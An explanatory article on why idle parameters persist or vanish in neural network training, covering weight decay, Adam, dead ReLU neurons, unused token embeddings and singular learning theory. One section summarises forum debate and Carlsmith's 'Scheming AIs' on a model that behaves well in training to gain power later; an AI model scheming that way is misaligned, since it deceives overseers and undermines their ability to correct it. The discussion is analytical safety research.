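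An explicit penalty can push a parameter toward zero regardless of its effect on the outputs. Weight decay, for example, shrinks every weight it applies to, at a rate covered in the next section. A penalty on activations is zero for a silent neuron, so it can create idle neurons without shrinking their weights. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) used an L1 penalty to make activations sparse and found that, at the recommended strength, more than 30% of neurons were inactive over a whole training step of about a million tokens. Stronger penalties made more neurons inactive.

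Gradient noise can push neurons towards silence or towards becoming copies of one another, but it cannot move a parameter that is idle on every training example, because that parameter's gradient is zero on every batch.

A parameter can occupy capacity that the network could use for another function. Using the parameter for that function would then lower the loss, and its gradient reflects this. But a ReLU neuron that outputs zero on all the training data gets no gradient, however short of capacity the network is.

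A network of fixed size performs the same multiplications for every input, whether or not its weights are zero, so zeroing idle weights does not make it run faster. Existing computation is therefore a disadvantage only if it has one of the four effects above.

### How natural selection differs

Natural selection removes useless structures in a different way. A population contains variants, offspring inherit their parents' traits, and variants that leave more offspring become more common. A useless organ still takes energy to grow and maintain, so animals with a smaller one can have an advantage. Random mutations also damage genes that selection no longer protects, so a useless structure may decay even if it takes little energy.

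Ordinary training updates a single network instead of selecting among a population of variants. Gradient descent calculates which small change to each parameter would lower the loss, and the weights carry over from one step to the next, which takes the place of inheritance. Some mathematical models of natural selection likewise amount to gradient ascent on average fitness. But the upkeep of unused organs lowers an animal's fitness, whereas unused neurons do not raise the training loss unless the designer adds a penalty. Idle parameters also undergo nothing like mutation.

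*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, an essay on an online forum, also argues that evolution and training store information differently. A genome has to specify a whole organism in limited space, which favours compact descriptions. Training sets every weight directly, so it has no such bottleneck.

### "Pruning as Evolution"

Shah and Khan (2026), in *Pruning as Evolution*, argue that selection does describe how networks lose redundant neurons. They give each neuron i a mass pᵢ, which multiplies the neuron's weights θᵢ, so its effective weights are pᵢθᵢ. All masses start at 1. The weights follow SGD, and the masses follow the replicator equation, a standard model of natural selection:

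dpᵢ/dt = pᵢ(φᵢ − φ̄), with φ̄ = Σⱼ pⱼφⱼ / Σⱼ pⱼ.

A neuron gains mass if its fitness φᵢ is above the weighted average φ̄ and loses mass if it is below. Fitness is defined as

φᵢ = |∂L/∂pᵢ| − 0.001 · pᵢ,

which is the sensitivity of the loss to the neuron's mass, minus a small charge on the mass itself. Shah and Khan also test a "normalised" version, but as written it is the same equation, and its results match the first to the last digit. A further version adds a mutation term so that neurons close to extinction can recover.

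They ran each version once, on a network with 768 hidden neurons that classifies handwritten digits. After training, deleting the 35% of neurons with the lowest masses reduced accuracy from 98.1% to about 95.5%, and deleting half reduced it to between 88.3% and 88.6%. They didn't compare this with deleting random neurons or those with the smallest weights, so it is unclear whether the masses identify redundant neurons better than chance.

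Every neuron's mass was still above 0.6 at the end of training, so none came close to extinction. The masses could not have fallen much lower with the settings used. Shah and Khan clip the selection signal at 0.1 and use a learning rate of 0.0005 for the masses. If the clipping applies to φᵢ − φ̄, selection can reduce a mass by at most 0.005% per step. Training took about 9,400 steps, so a neuron that lost the maximum at every step would still have a mass of about 0.63. More than a third of the neurons ended within 0.01 of this minimum. A longer run might have reduced their masses to zero, but Shah and Khan don't report one.

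The definition of fitness is a bigger problem. With both masses at 1, the two-weight example at (0.9, −0.3) gives ∂L/∂p₁ = 0.9 · (−0.4) = −0.36 and ∂L/∂p₂ = −0.3 · (−0.4) = 0.12. Increasing p₁ would therefore lower the loss, while increasing p₂ would raise it. Gradient descent uses these signs, but the fitness formula discards them and so counts the harm from w₂ as a contribution. Once training has converged, both derivatives are zero, so a weight that produces the whole output is no fitter than an idle one.

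Selection therefore explains the removal of idle parameters in ordinary training no better than the gradient does. In Shah and Khan's model, an idle neuron loses mass while other neurons are still learning because its fitness is below average. This depends on a rule they added to make neurons compete, which ordinary training doesn't have. Their model is better understood as a pruning method than as an account of what SGD does by itself. They acknowledge that the framework isn't designed for networks dominated by redundancy, and that selection may fail to separate neurons with very similar activity.

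### Does gradient descent leave room for idle computation?

People on AI safety forums have argued over whether a trained network could contain computation that doesn't help with its training task, such as pursuing an unrelated goal. One side says it couldn't, because gradient descent adjusts every weight and so would change any unhelpful weights until they helped. That side also argues that such computation is unlikely to arise in the first place, because far more settings of the weights do the task without it than with it.

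Large networks have spare neurons that training may never use. A computation that rarely affects the output has a tiny gradient, so training may end before removing it. Some functions may also be so entangled with useful ones that no small change can remove them without damaging the useful ones.

The training loss gives idle parameters zero gradient, so gradient descent does not change them. It is more likely to adjust computation that regularly affects the output, like the neuron whose interference halved in 700 steps. But if that neuron interfered on one example in a million instead of one in a hundred, halving the effect would take about 7 million steps. Adam can speed this up by enlarging steps where gradients are small. How much this helps depends on the run, because Adam has little to average when a gradient appears in very few batches.

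A single shared weight is enough to show the effect of entanglement. Suppose a weight u does something useful, with a best value of 1, and also has a small unwanted effect, so that

L = ½(u − 1)² + ½ · 0.01 · u².

The loss is lowest at u = 1/1.01 ≈ 0.99. Training removes only about 1% of the unwanted effect, because removing more would raise the loss. In a larger network, training might lead another neuron to cancel the effect, but the computation that produces it would remain.

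One participant gave an extreme example of entanglement based on homomorphic encryption, a technique for computing on encrypted data without decrypting it. If a network contained a computation in this form, any small change would turn its results into nonsense, so gradient descent could not remove it piece by piece. The participant thought such a structure was unlikely to form and offered it only to show that one could exist. A critic objected that the network could start memorising the cases it got wrong, so even this might not be a true local minimum.

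The critic conceded that a side computation might persist once it existed, but not that training would create one. A zero gradient can explain only why a computation persists. Neurons that were idle from the start still have their random initial weights, which are unlikely to carry out any organised computation, so an organised computation that is now idle most likely affected the loss earlier in training.

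### Short programs and fixed budgets

According to a related argument, training favours simple solutions, and a short program is the simplest kind. If this were true, training would disfavour superfluous parameters even without a penalty. People have used the argument to predict that networks will learn to search, that is, to evaluate many candidate actions and pick the best, because a search procedure with a simple objective is a compact way to describe complicated behaviour.

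*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* disputes this. Human programmers prefer short programs because their own time is scarce and computing time is plentiful. Gradient descent instead adjusts the parameters of a computation whose size is already fixed, for example 50 serial steps with 100 million multiplications each. A shorter description does not reduce the size of this computation, while search takes up steps and memory that a better set of direct rules could have used. The essay makes an exception for tasks with few regularities, such as randomly generated mazes, where search may be the best use of those steps and memory.

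Commenters on the essay replied that length may matter indirectly, because behaviours with short descriptions might occupy more of parameter space, so a search from a random starting point would find them more often. The essay's author answered with the example of a model that is a single square matrix. Simple behaviours that merge different inputs do occupy more volume than any one invertible matrix, but almost every random matrix is invertible, so the pressure towards simplicity is negligible in this case.

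Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, weighs simplicity against speed for a model that behaves well in training in order to gain power later. Such a model might be simpler to specify, but toy calculations suggest this would save only about 100 parameters, and Carlsmith doubts that SGD favors simplicity strongly enough for that to matter. The model would also have to do extra reasoning. If this disadvantage clearly outweighs the benefit of simplicity, even a modest preference for speed could rule out such a model. In a network of fixed size, though, the extra reasoning doesn't make a run slower, so it is a disadvantage only if the task could use the same layers and neurons for something else.

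### The counting argument

Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for statistical models with redundant parameters, turns the idea about volume into a calculation. It describes a Bayesian learner, which assigns a probability to every setting of the parameters instead of choosing one. The learner starts with a prior density ρ(w). After n examples, it makes the probability of each setting proportional to ρ(w)e^(−nL(w)), where L is the average loss measured in nats (units of natural logarithm). The total for a region of parameter space determines its free energy,

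F = −log ∫ ρ(w) e^(−nL(w)) dw.

A region with lower free energy is more probable. If its free energy is 5 nats lower than another region's, it is about 150 (e⁵) times as probable.

Suppose the data fully determine one parameter w, so that near its best value w* the loss is ½h(w − w*)². With n examples, the integral of ρ(w)exp(−n × loss) over w, where ρ is the prior, is approximately ρ(w*)√(2π/(nh)), and its negative logarithm is ½ log n plus a constant. For an idle parameter, the exponential doesn't depend on w, so the prior integrates to 1 and contributes 0 to the negative logarithm. With a million examples, ½ log n is 6.9 nats. If two groups of solutions have the same loss but one has an idle parameter where the other has a determined one, the group with the idle parameter is therefore about 1,000 times as probable, apart from the constants.

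By this count, even Carlsmith's 100 parameters would matter, since they come to about 690 nats. But the loss term grows in proportion to n, and 690 nats over a million examples is only 0.0007 nats per example. A solution that needs 100 more determined parameters is still favored if it lowers the average loss by more than that.

In general, the free energy near a solution is approximately

F ≈ nL(w*) + λ log n,

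where λ is the learning coefficient. It measures how fast the volume of good settings shrinks as the tolerance becomes stricter. If V(ε) is the volume of settings near the solution whose loss is within ε of the minimum, then V(ε) ∝ ε^λ for small ε, as Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, explain. In the two-weight example, these settings form a strip of width proportional to √ε around the line w₁ + w₂ = 1, so λ = ½ even though there are two weights. If the data determined both weights, the strip would shrink to an ellipse with an area proportional to ε, and λ would be 1. Simplicity in this theory means a smaller λ and not fewer parameters, as *Math for AI safety* (2026) puts it.

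Surplus neurons can add many parameters without adding any directions in which the loss is curved. *Escape dynamics and implicit bias of one-pass SGD in overparameterized quadratic networks* (2026) counts the flat directions, those with zero curvature, in networks whose neurons square their weighted inputs. With N inputs, p neurons and a task that needs only p* of them, rotational symmetry accounts for pp* − p*(p* + 1)/2 flat directions and the surplus neurons for another (N − p*)(p − p*). For example, if there are 100 inputs and the task needs two neurons, a network with two neurons has 200 weights and one flat direction. A third neuron adds 100 weights and 100 flat directions, so both networks have 199 curved directions.

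The loss can still rise along a direction with zero curvature, as a higher power of the distance x. If it rises as x⁴, the range of x with a loss below ε is proportional to ε^¼. The parameter then adds ¼ to λ, a penalty of 3.5 nats at a million examples, compared with 6.9 if the loss rises as x².

*Simple versus Short*, another forum essay, finds such intermediate costs in computer programs. It gives each symbol of a program a small chance of being misread. If the program still produces the right output after some misreadings of a symbol, that symbol costs less than ½ log n. A longer program that corrects its own errors can therefore count as simpler than a shorter one that doesn't. The essay suggests backup heads in transformers as a possible example, but notes that nobody knows whether training favours this kind of error correction.

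Researchers estimate λ around a trained solution w* by sampling nearby settings at random, with a preference for low loss. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) gives the estimate as

λ̂ = nβ[E L(w) − L(w*)],

where E L(w) is the average loss of the samples and β sets how strongly the sampling favours low loss. A fully determined parameter raises the average loss by 1/(2nβ), which adds ½ to the estimate, and an idle one adds nothing. For large models, the samplers use small batches of data to save time, and *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) notes that this loses the formal guarantee of unbiased sampling.

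The argument implies that solutions with many idle parameters are favoured, but not that those parameters shrink to zero. The data contain no information about an idle parameter, so a Bayesian learner's probabilities for its value stay the same as in the prior, including the probabilities of large values.

### Whether SGD behaves like a Bayesian learner

Singular learning theory is exact for Bayesian learning, but networks train by gradient descent. Langevin dynamics is one link between the two. It adds random noise to gradient descent and, over a long time, visits each parameter setting in proportion to its Bayesian probability. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) shows that SGD would behave like Langevin dynamics if its gradient noise were the same everywhere and equally strong in all directions. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via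 Singular Learning Theory* (2026) replaces these conditions with weaker assumptions, including small steps, small batches and noise that changes slowly across parameter space.

The condition of equal noise fails completely for idle parameters. The noise in SGD comes from differences between the gradients of individual examples, and for an idle parameter these differences are all zero. Langevin dynamics would move the parameter randomly, but SGD leaves it in place. In the two-weight example, every gradient points along (1, 1), so SGD can never move along the line of solutions. The results may still look Bayesian across many runs, because the random starting points make the solutions vary.

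Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, compared how often training reached each function with that function's Bayesian probability. They trained between 10,000 and a million networks for each experiment, on small two-class tasks such as sorting images or film reviews. They treated two networks as the same function if they gave the same labels on a test set. They estimated the Bayesian probabilities with Gaussian processes, which are exact for infinitely wide Bayesian networks. The two sets of probabilities correlated strongly for SGD and for variants such as Adam, with smaller differences that depended on the optimiser and the batch size.

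This is good evidence that volume in parameter space strongly influences which function a small network learns. It can't show what happens to redundant parameters, because all settings that compute the same function count as one. The result is the same whether the weights end at (1, 0), (½, ½) or (1.1, −0.1).

Hennick and De Baerdemacker compared regions of parameter space instead. They model late training as diffusion through a porous material, in which the local learning coefficient affects how easily the weights can move. Under this model, SGD's long-run distribution is the Bayesian one with more weight on regions that training can easily reach. They trained many copies of a small network on two-dimensional points in two crescent-shaped groups, then sorted the solutions into clusters. The solutions were concentrated at low learning coefficients. SGD favoured one cluster more than the Bayesian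 estimate did, but the two distributions almost coincided once the estimate was corrected for how easily training reaches each region (a KL divergence of 0.009). They chose the scale of this correction by comparing the model with the observed SGD solutions, which makes the close match less surprising. Their theory also assumes that training settles into a steady state, and it doesn't fully cover optimisers like Adam.

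*The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior and sloped valleys in the loss landscape*, a forum essay with experiments, raises a different objection, which is that SGD is greedy and takes whatever lowers the loss now. Suppose one solution consists of two circuits that each need 10 parameters set correctly and each lower the loss independently, while another is a single circuit that needs all 20 at once. Both solutions determine 20 parameters, so simply counting them doesn't distinguish the two. If each parameter had only two options, guessing the two circuits one after the other would take at most 2 · 2¹⁰ = 2,048 attempts, whereas guessing the single circuit could take about a million. SGD follows gradients and doesn't guess, but the essay predicts that it will favour solutions it can build in parts.

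The essay's experiments used images that each showed a digit and a pattern with the same label, so either was enough to classify the image. The network learned a circuit for each at similar rates. Suppressing one circuit raised the loss noticeably, although the other still worked. Suppose each circuit recognises 90% of the images, independently of the other, and the network guesses among ten labels when no circuit recognises the image. With one circuit, the average loss is 0.1 · log 10 ≈ 0.23. With two, both fail on only 1% of images, and the loss falls to 0.023. The gradient can therefore maintain both circuits even when they look redundant. The essay suggests that this may change in networks with too few parameters for everything they could learn, where new circuits may overwrite old ones.

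## How weight decay shrinks parameters that do no work

Weight decay shrinks a weight even when the loss gives it no gradient. At every step, AdamW, the version of Adam that many developers use for language models, applies Adam's update and also subtracts a fraction ηλ of the weight's current value. Here η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay (unrelated to the learning coefficient, which shares the symbol). In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) describe λ = 0.1 as the default in many language-model training runs.

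An idle weight gets no update from Adam, so each step simply multiplies it by 1 − ηλ. Starting from w₀, its value after t steps is

wₜ = (1 − ηλ)ᵗ w₀ ≈ e^(−ηλt) w₀.

With a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ and a decay coefficient λ of 0.1, each step multiplies an unused weight by 0.99997. Half of the weight is left after about 23,000 steps, and about 5% after 100,000. Most runs lower the learning rate during training, which slows the decay. The fraction left is then about e^(−λS), where S is the sum of the learning rates over all steps. If the rate falls linearly from 3 × 10⁻⁴ to zero over the 100,000 steps, S is half as large as at a constant rate, and about 22% of the weight is left.

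Decay also shrinks combinations of weights that don't affect the loss. In the two-weight example, plain gradient descent with decay shrinks the difference w₁ − w₂ at the same rate as an idle parameter. This favours equal copies, as discussed in the next section.

### Weak contributions disappear too

Decay competes with the gradient when a weight affects the loss. For a single weight whose best value is s, the loss with an L2 penalty is ½(s − w)² + (λ/2)w², and its minimum is at w = s/(1 + λ). The penalty makes this weight a little smaller, but the weight reaches zero only if s is zero.

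A neuron's contribution is a product of two weights, and the result is different. Suppose a neuron has input weight w and output weight a, and its best contribution without a penalty would be s ≥ 0. The penalised loss is

½(s − aw)² + (λ/2)(a² + w²).

Since (|a| − |w|)² cannot be negative, a² + w² is at least 2|aw|, with equality when the two weights are equally large. A contribution p = aw therefore adds at least λ|p| to the loss, and it is enough to minimise ½(s − p)² + λ|p|. For positive p, the derivative is p − s + λ. It is zero at p = s − λ if s is larger than λ. If s is smaller, the derivative is positive for every positive p, so the best contribution is zero. The result is

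aw = max(s − λ, 0).

With λ = 0.1, a neuron with s = 0.5 keeps a contribution of 0.4, with both weights at about 0.63. A neuron with s = 0.08 disappears, although it could have lowered the unpenalised loss by 0.0032. An L2 penalty on two layers of weights acts like an L1 penalty on the neuron as a whole, so it removes weakly useful neurons as well as useless ones.

Weak neurons take longer to disappear than idle ones. When both weights are small and equal, each step of gradient descent multiplies them by about 1 + η(s − λ). The neuron with s = 0.08 shrinks a fifth as fast as an idle one, so training may end before it disappears.

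This threshold applies to gradient descent on the penalised loss. AdamW has no such single threshold, because Adam divides each gradient by its recent typical size. If a weight's gradient points the same way on every batch, Adam moves the weight by about η per step however small the gradient is, and decay of strength 0.1 balances that only when the weight reaches 10. If a weight matters only rarely, decay balances its updates at a much smaller value. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* trained its models using Adam with averaging constants of 0.9 and 0.95. With these settings, one isolated gradient moves a weight by about 6η in total. If such a gradient arrives once every 10,000 steps, decay of the same strength balances it at a weight of about 0.006, less than a third of those models' typical initial weight of 0.02.

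### An L2 penalty inside Adam

Weight decay and an L2 penalty are the same rule in plain SGD, where adding λw to the gradient multiplies an idle weight by 1 − ηλ at each step. They differ in Adam, which divides the running average of the gradient by the root of the running average of its square. An idle weight's only gradient is the penalty's λw, so the average is about λw and the root is about λ|w|. Their ratio is close to 1 or −1, so each step moves the weight towards zero by almost the full learning rate, whatever the value of λ.

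With a learning rate of 0.001, Adam with an L2 penalty can shrink an idle weight from 0.02 to near zero in about 20 steps, while AdamW with λ = 0.1 needs about 7,000 steps to halve it. Adam shrinks the weight this quickly only after any earlier, larger gradients have faded from its running average of squared gradients. Until then, they inflate the denominator of the update and slow the shrinkage. With a common setting that averages over about 1,000 steps, this delay can last for thousands of steps after a weight becomes idle.

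Yaguchi, Suzuki and colleagues analysed the same effect for ReLU networks in *Adam Induces Implicit Weight Sparsity in Rectifier Neural Networks* (2018). They assumed that the penalty dominates the gradient of rarely active neurons, and derived that Adam needs on the order of log log(1/δ) steps to shrink a weight to size δ, while SGD with momentum needs on the order of log(1/δ). Tightening δ from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹² doubles log(1/δ) but raises log log(1/δ) by only about a quarter. In their experiments on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, deleting the weights that had reached zero shrank the networks, and performance stayed good.

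### Filters that vanish during ordinary training

The most detailed experiments on this come from Mehta, Kim and Theobalt (2019), in *On Implicit Filter Level Sparsity in Convolutional Neural Networks*. They studied image classifiers made of filters, small sets of weights that a network applies at every position of an image. Their main network had seven layers of filters, each followed by batch normalisation and a ReLU. Batch normalisation rescales a filter's outputs over the batch to a mean of zero and a variance of one, then computes

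y = γx̂ + β,

where x̂ is the rescaled output and γ and β are trainable. If γ is close to zero, the filter's response no longer depends on the image. Mehta and colleagues counted a filter as inactive if |γ| was below 0.001, and zeroing all such filters did not change the test error. A second count, of filters with no activation above 10⁻¹² on any training image, gave nearly the same numbers.

| Optimiser | Penalty | CIFAR-10: inactive filters | CIFAR-10: test error | CIFAR-100: inactive filters | CIFAR-100: test error |
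|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | L2, 0.0001 | 0% | 11.8% | 0% | 37.4% |
| SGD | L2, 0.001 | 27% | 21.8% | 23% | 47.1% |
| SGD | decay, 0.0001 | 0% | 12.4% | 0% | 37.7% |
| Adam | none | 0% | 11.0% | 0% | 40.3% |
| Adam | L2, 0.0001 | 70% | 10.5% | 47% | 36.6% |
| Adam | decay, 0.0001 | 40% | 11.2% | 3% | 36.2% |
| Adadelta | L2, 0.0002 | 40% | 11.3% | 3% | 35.4% |
| Adagrad | L2, 0.005 | 56% | 11.3% | 25% | 35.9% |

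Adadelta and Adagrad, like Adam, scale each parameter's steps using its past gradients. All three produced many inactive filters while maintaining good accuracy, whereas SGD produced many only when the penalty was strong enough to damage the classifier. No filters became inactive without a penalty.

The faster shrinkage from L2 inside Adam explains part of the difference, but Adam also lost filters with plain decay. In these experiments, decay of 0.0001 multiplied each weight by 0.9999 per step under both optimisers, and any later cut in the learning rate reduced the decay proportionally. At the initial rate, an idle γ falls from 1 to 0.001 in about 69,000 steps, or 55 passes through CIFAR-10 in batches of 40. Training lasted more than 300 passes, so an idle filter would have vanished under SGD too. SGD lost none, so its filters must still have been receiving useful gradients.

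Mehta and colleagues trace this to Adam learning more selective features, which are active on less of the data. For positive γ, a ReLU passes a gradient only where x̂ is above −β/γ. In the sixth layer, with a penalty too weak to remove anything, all of Adam's filters had negative β and were active on at most about half of the data. Some of SGD's filters had positive β and were active on more. A selective filter gets gradients less often, but the penalty shrinks it at every step. They did not explain why Adam learns more selective features, and their follow-up, *Implicit Filter Sparsification In Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), leaves that question for further study.

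Larger batches left fewer filters inactive, as expected from this account. A larger batch is more likely to contain an image that activates a selective filter, so the filter gets a gradient at more steps. On CIFAR-100, with Adam and an L2 penalty of 0.0001, the share of inactive filters fell from 57% with batches of 20 to 29% with batches of 160. The test error rose from 35.2% to 44.3%, so the extra active filters did not help on new images. They may not have caused the rise, though, because the runs had equal numbers of steps, so those with larger batches went through the data more times.

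The share of inactive filters also depended on how much spare capacity the network had. Reducing most layers to a quarter of their width cut that share from 70% to 23% on CIFAR-10 and from 46% to zero on CIFAR-100. Training on rendered objects left 70% of the filters inactive when the backgrounds were clean, compared with 57% when they were cluttered.

In VGG-16, a larger and older image classifier with 13 layers of filters, Adam with an L2 penalty left 83–86% of the filters inactive on CIFAR-10 and 69–76% on CIFAR-100, depending on the batch size. Mehta and colleagues put the overall range at 70–80%. Most of the inactive filters were in the later layers, and on CIFAR-10 each of the last five layers lost 96–99% of its filters. Ordinary training with a batch size of 160 removed 83% of the filters at a test error of 6.5%, whereas an earlier pruning method had removed 37% at 6.6%.

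These figures depend heavily on the task. On ImageNet, the same training method left only 292 of VGG-16's 4,224 filters inactive, about 7%, and the seven-layer network lost at most 0.2%. The high percentages came from CIFAR-10, which requires a far smaller network than VGG-16. Experiments by Yaguchi and colleagues independently support the link between Adam, L2 and vanishing units, but they also used small image tasks.

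### Vocabulary entries that never appear in the text

Some weights in a language model are idle because they belong to tokens that never appear in the training text. The model's input embedding is a matrix with one row of numbers for each token in its vocabulary, and the model uses a row only when that token appears in the text. Developers often build the vocabulary from different text than the model trains on, so some tokens rarely or never appear in training. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, found such tokens in every model they tested, typically 0.1–1% of the vocabulary. If a token never appears, its input row gets no gradient throughout training.

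Developers apply weight decay to the embedding rows of unused tokens in different ways, which creates a natural experiment. Version 1 of the language model OLMo had no weight decay, and its unused rows did not approach zero. Version 1.7 applied decay to the embeddings, and its unused rows had norms close to zero. In GPT-NeoX and Pythia, decay affected only weights that took part in the current step, so the norms of unused rows stayed small but clearly above zero. The two OLMo versions also differ in other ways, but most of those differences cannot affect a row that receives no gradient.

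Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested the decay formula in *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models*. They found 251 rows with norms below 10⁻⁶ in OLMoE-1B-7B, a model with public training data. The formula gives an exponent between −26 and −27 for an idle row, based on the learning rates over the model's 5.13 trillion training tokens. The norms of 250 of the 251 rows lay between 3.23 × 10⁻¹² and 3.50 × 10⁻¹², which corresponds to an exponent of about −26.3, so decay had shrunk these rows by a factor of more than 200 billion.

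None of the 251 tokens occurred in a sample of 364 million tokens from the training data, whereas every token that did occur had a row with a norm of at least 0.11. The sample is less than 0.01% of the full text, so the 251 tokens may still occur elsewhere in it. Their nearly equal norms are stronger evidence that they were absent, because a token that appeared late in training would have a row with a much larger norm. The one outlier, with a norm of 6.5 × 10⁻⁷, may have appeared late in training.

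The output matrix differs from the input matrix because its rows receive gradients even for tokens that never appear. To predict the next token, the model computes a logit uᵢ · h for each token i, where h is the final residual stream and uᵢ is the token's output row, then converts the logits into probabilities pᵢ that add up to one. For a token that is never the correct answer, the gradient with respect to uᵢ is pᵢh, so every step pushes the row away from h. Unused output rows all move in a similar direction, and Land and Bartolo used this to detect unused tokens. Liu and colleagues found that 92% of 979 tokens with vanishing input rows had output rows of at least 0.3 times the median norm.

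Some models use one matrix for both the input and output embeddings, and this tying prevents the input rows from becoming idle. Liu and colleagues searched 291 published models for input rows below 10⁻⁶, counting only tokens that ordinary text can produce. They found such rows in none of the 101 tied models and in 67 of the 190 untied ones.

In models with tied embeddings, the push from the output side also changes the input embeddings. *To See the Unseen* (2026) reports that in all four sizes of Gemma 3, a tied model with 99 deliberately unused tokens, the rows for the unused tokens are more similar to one another than the rows for ordinary tokens. Fine-tuning with the unused tokens as symbols took about 5,000 steps to reach 90% accuracy on a reasoning task, compared with fewer than 500 for letters or adjectives. The similarity of the rows may explain the slower learning.

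A small norm alone doesn't prove that weight decay shrank a parameter. Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?*, measured rows that exist only to pad the vocabulary to a convenient size. The median norm of these rows was 0.23 in Qwen3.8-27B, compared with 0.93 for ordinary tokens, and 0.02 in MiniMax-M3.1-Flash, compared with 1.60. Their initial values are unknown, so they could have started small, decayed partway, or both. In MiniCPM5-2B, the unused rows were exactly zero. The decay formula never produces an exact zero, and Zhang and colleagues describe these rows as zeroed, which suggests a deliberate reset.

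### How ReLU neurons die and revive

An unused embedding row gets a gradient again as soon as its token appears. A silent ReLU neuron is harder to recover because its own weights keep its weighted input plus bias negative, and it gets no gradient while that sum is negative.

One large gradient step can silence a neuron. Suppose the input x lies between 0 and 1, the weight is 0.5 and the bias is 0.1, so z = 0.5x + 0.1 is always positive and the neuron is always active. On one batch, the gradient with respect to z is 1 and the input is 0.6, so the gradient is 0.6 for the weight and 1 for the bias. With a learning rate of 0.5, the weight falls to 0.2 and the bias to −0.4. The largest value z can now take is −0.2, at x = 1, so the neuron is silent on every input and gradient descent cannot undo the step.

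Whether the neuron can recover through decay depends on its bias. If decay multiplies the weight and the bias by the same factor, z keeps its sign and the neuron stays silent while it shrinks. Many training recipes exempt biases from decay, which allows a neuron with a positive bias to recover. For example, a neuron with an input weight of −1, a bias of 0.5 and inputs between 0.6 and 1 is always silent. Once decay has brought the weight to about −0.83, z becomes positive at x = 0.6. At the rate in the first example, this takes about 6,000 steps. A neuron with a negative bias, such as the one that died in a single step, cannot recover this way.

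Neurons beyond the first layer can also revive because earlier layers keep learning and change their inputs. New training data can have the same effect. A leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative sums by a small number instead of zero, always passes some gradient. In the experiments by Mehta and colleagues, however, it reduced the inactive share on CIFAR-100 only from 47% to 41%, while lowering the learning rate of γ reduced it to 33%. The penalty outweighed weak gradients, and restoring a small gradient for negative sums did little to change that.

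A penalty on activations can silence neurons much faster than decay shrinks them. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model of *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, an L1 penalty silenced over 30% of the neurons, most of them within the first 1,000 of 30,000 steps. Once a neuron is silent, only decay changes its weights. With that model's settings, the decay formula gives an idle weight roughly a fifth to a quarter of its original size by the end of the run, so a silent neuron may still have sizeable weights. Decay cannot reactivate the neuron, because these layers have no biases.

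Two remedies prevented nearly all of these deaths. The first was to replace the input weights of every silent neuron after each step with 90% of their old values plus 10% of a fresh random draw. Average accuracy on seven tests was 46.6%, compared with 46.2% without the remedy and 46.4% for a model without the penalty. The average number of active neurons per token stayed at 29 out of 5,632 in each layer. The second remedy was to train without the penalty for 5,000 steps and then raise it gradually. This left 108 neurons active on average, even with a stronger final penalty, and accuracy was 45.9%. The differences in accuracy are too small to show that the silent neurons mattered to performance.

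In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from the results of its own actions, so its training data change as it improves. Researchers in that field call a neuron dormant when its average activation is a tiny fraction of its layer's average. A dormant neuron may still respond weakly, or only to situations the agent no longer meets, so it isn't necessarily dead. But if too many neurons go dormant, few are left to learn what the next situations require. Han and colleagues list several remedies for networks that lose their ability to learn in this and similar settings, including reinitialising the least useful weights, shrinking all weights and adding noise to them, and pulling weights towards their initial values instead of zero.

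### Weights that shrink without losing their function

A weight can shrink even when the network uses it. If normalisation follows a layer, it divides out the size of the layer's output, so multiplying all the layer's weights by the same positive number leaves the network's function unchanged. A small γ, the normalisation's scale parameter, is therefore a better sign that a filter is inactive than small weights in the filter itself.

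Decay still affects such a layer, because the size of its weights determines how far each step turns them. Rescaling the weight vector w doesn't change the loss, so the gradient is perpendicular to w. The gradient's length is G/‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of w and G depends only on its direction. A step of SGD with learning rate η turns w by an angle of about ηG/‖w‖². Halving the weights quadruples this angle, as if the learning rate were four times as large.

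The weights eventually settle at a size where two effects balance. Each gradient step lengthens the vector slightly, because it is at right angles to it, and adds η²G²/‖w‖² to the squared length. Decay subtracts about 2ηλ‖w‖². If G stays roughly constant, setting the two equal gives

angle per step = √(2ηλ).

With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, the vector turns by 0.01 radians, a little over half a degree, at every step. In this balance, decay sets the speed of learning but doesn't remove any parameters.

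Comparing runs with and without decay cannot isolate the effect of removing idle weights. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares language models with a billion parameters trained both ways. In a single pass over 96 billion tokens, models without decay learned faster, and decay brought no benefit. When conventional models, which predict text one token at a time, made 96 passes over one billion tokens, those without decay did much worse on new text. In every case, the overall size of the parameters grew more without decay. The benefit after many passes fits the older view that decay limits memorisation, but the experiments don't show which weights were responsible.

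### Decay and the ability to learn new tasks

To study how weight decay affects later training, Han and colleagues pretrained Llama-2 and OLMo-2 models of up to 4 billion parameters with different values of λ, then fine-tuned each on twelve tasks in reasoning, language understanding and safety. Models pretrained with more decay than the default of 0.1 generally adapted better, unless the decay was strong enough to spoil pretraining.

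The best weight decay strength, λ, depended on the length of training. With 20 training tokens per parameter, pretraining loss was lowest when λ was between 0.5 and 1.0, and fine-tuned models did best on the reasoning tasks when λ was 1.0. With 140 tokens per parameter, a one-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model had its lowest pretraining loss when λ was 0.1. Pretraining with λ at 0.3 made the model worse at predicting its pretraining text but gave the best results after fine-tuning.

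Stronger decay removes idle weights much more thoroughly. At a fixed learning rate, raising λ from 0.1 to 1.0 multiplies the exponent by ten, so a weight that would have shrunk to 5% of its initial value shrinks to about 10⁻¹³ of it. Han and colleagues find that decay makes representations easier to separate with a simple linear rule, constrains attention matrices more, and reduces overfitting. Each of these effects could come from changes to weights that remain in use, so they don't show that decay helps by clearing out unused parameters.

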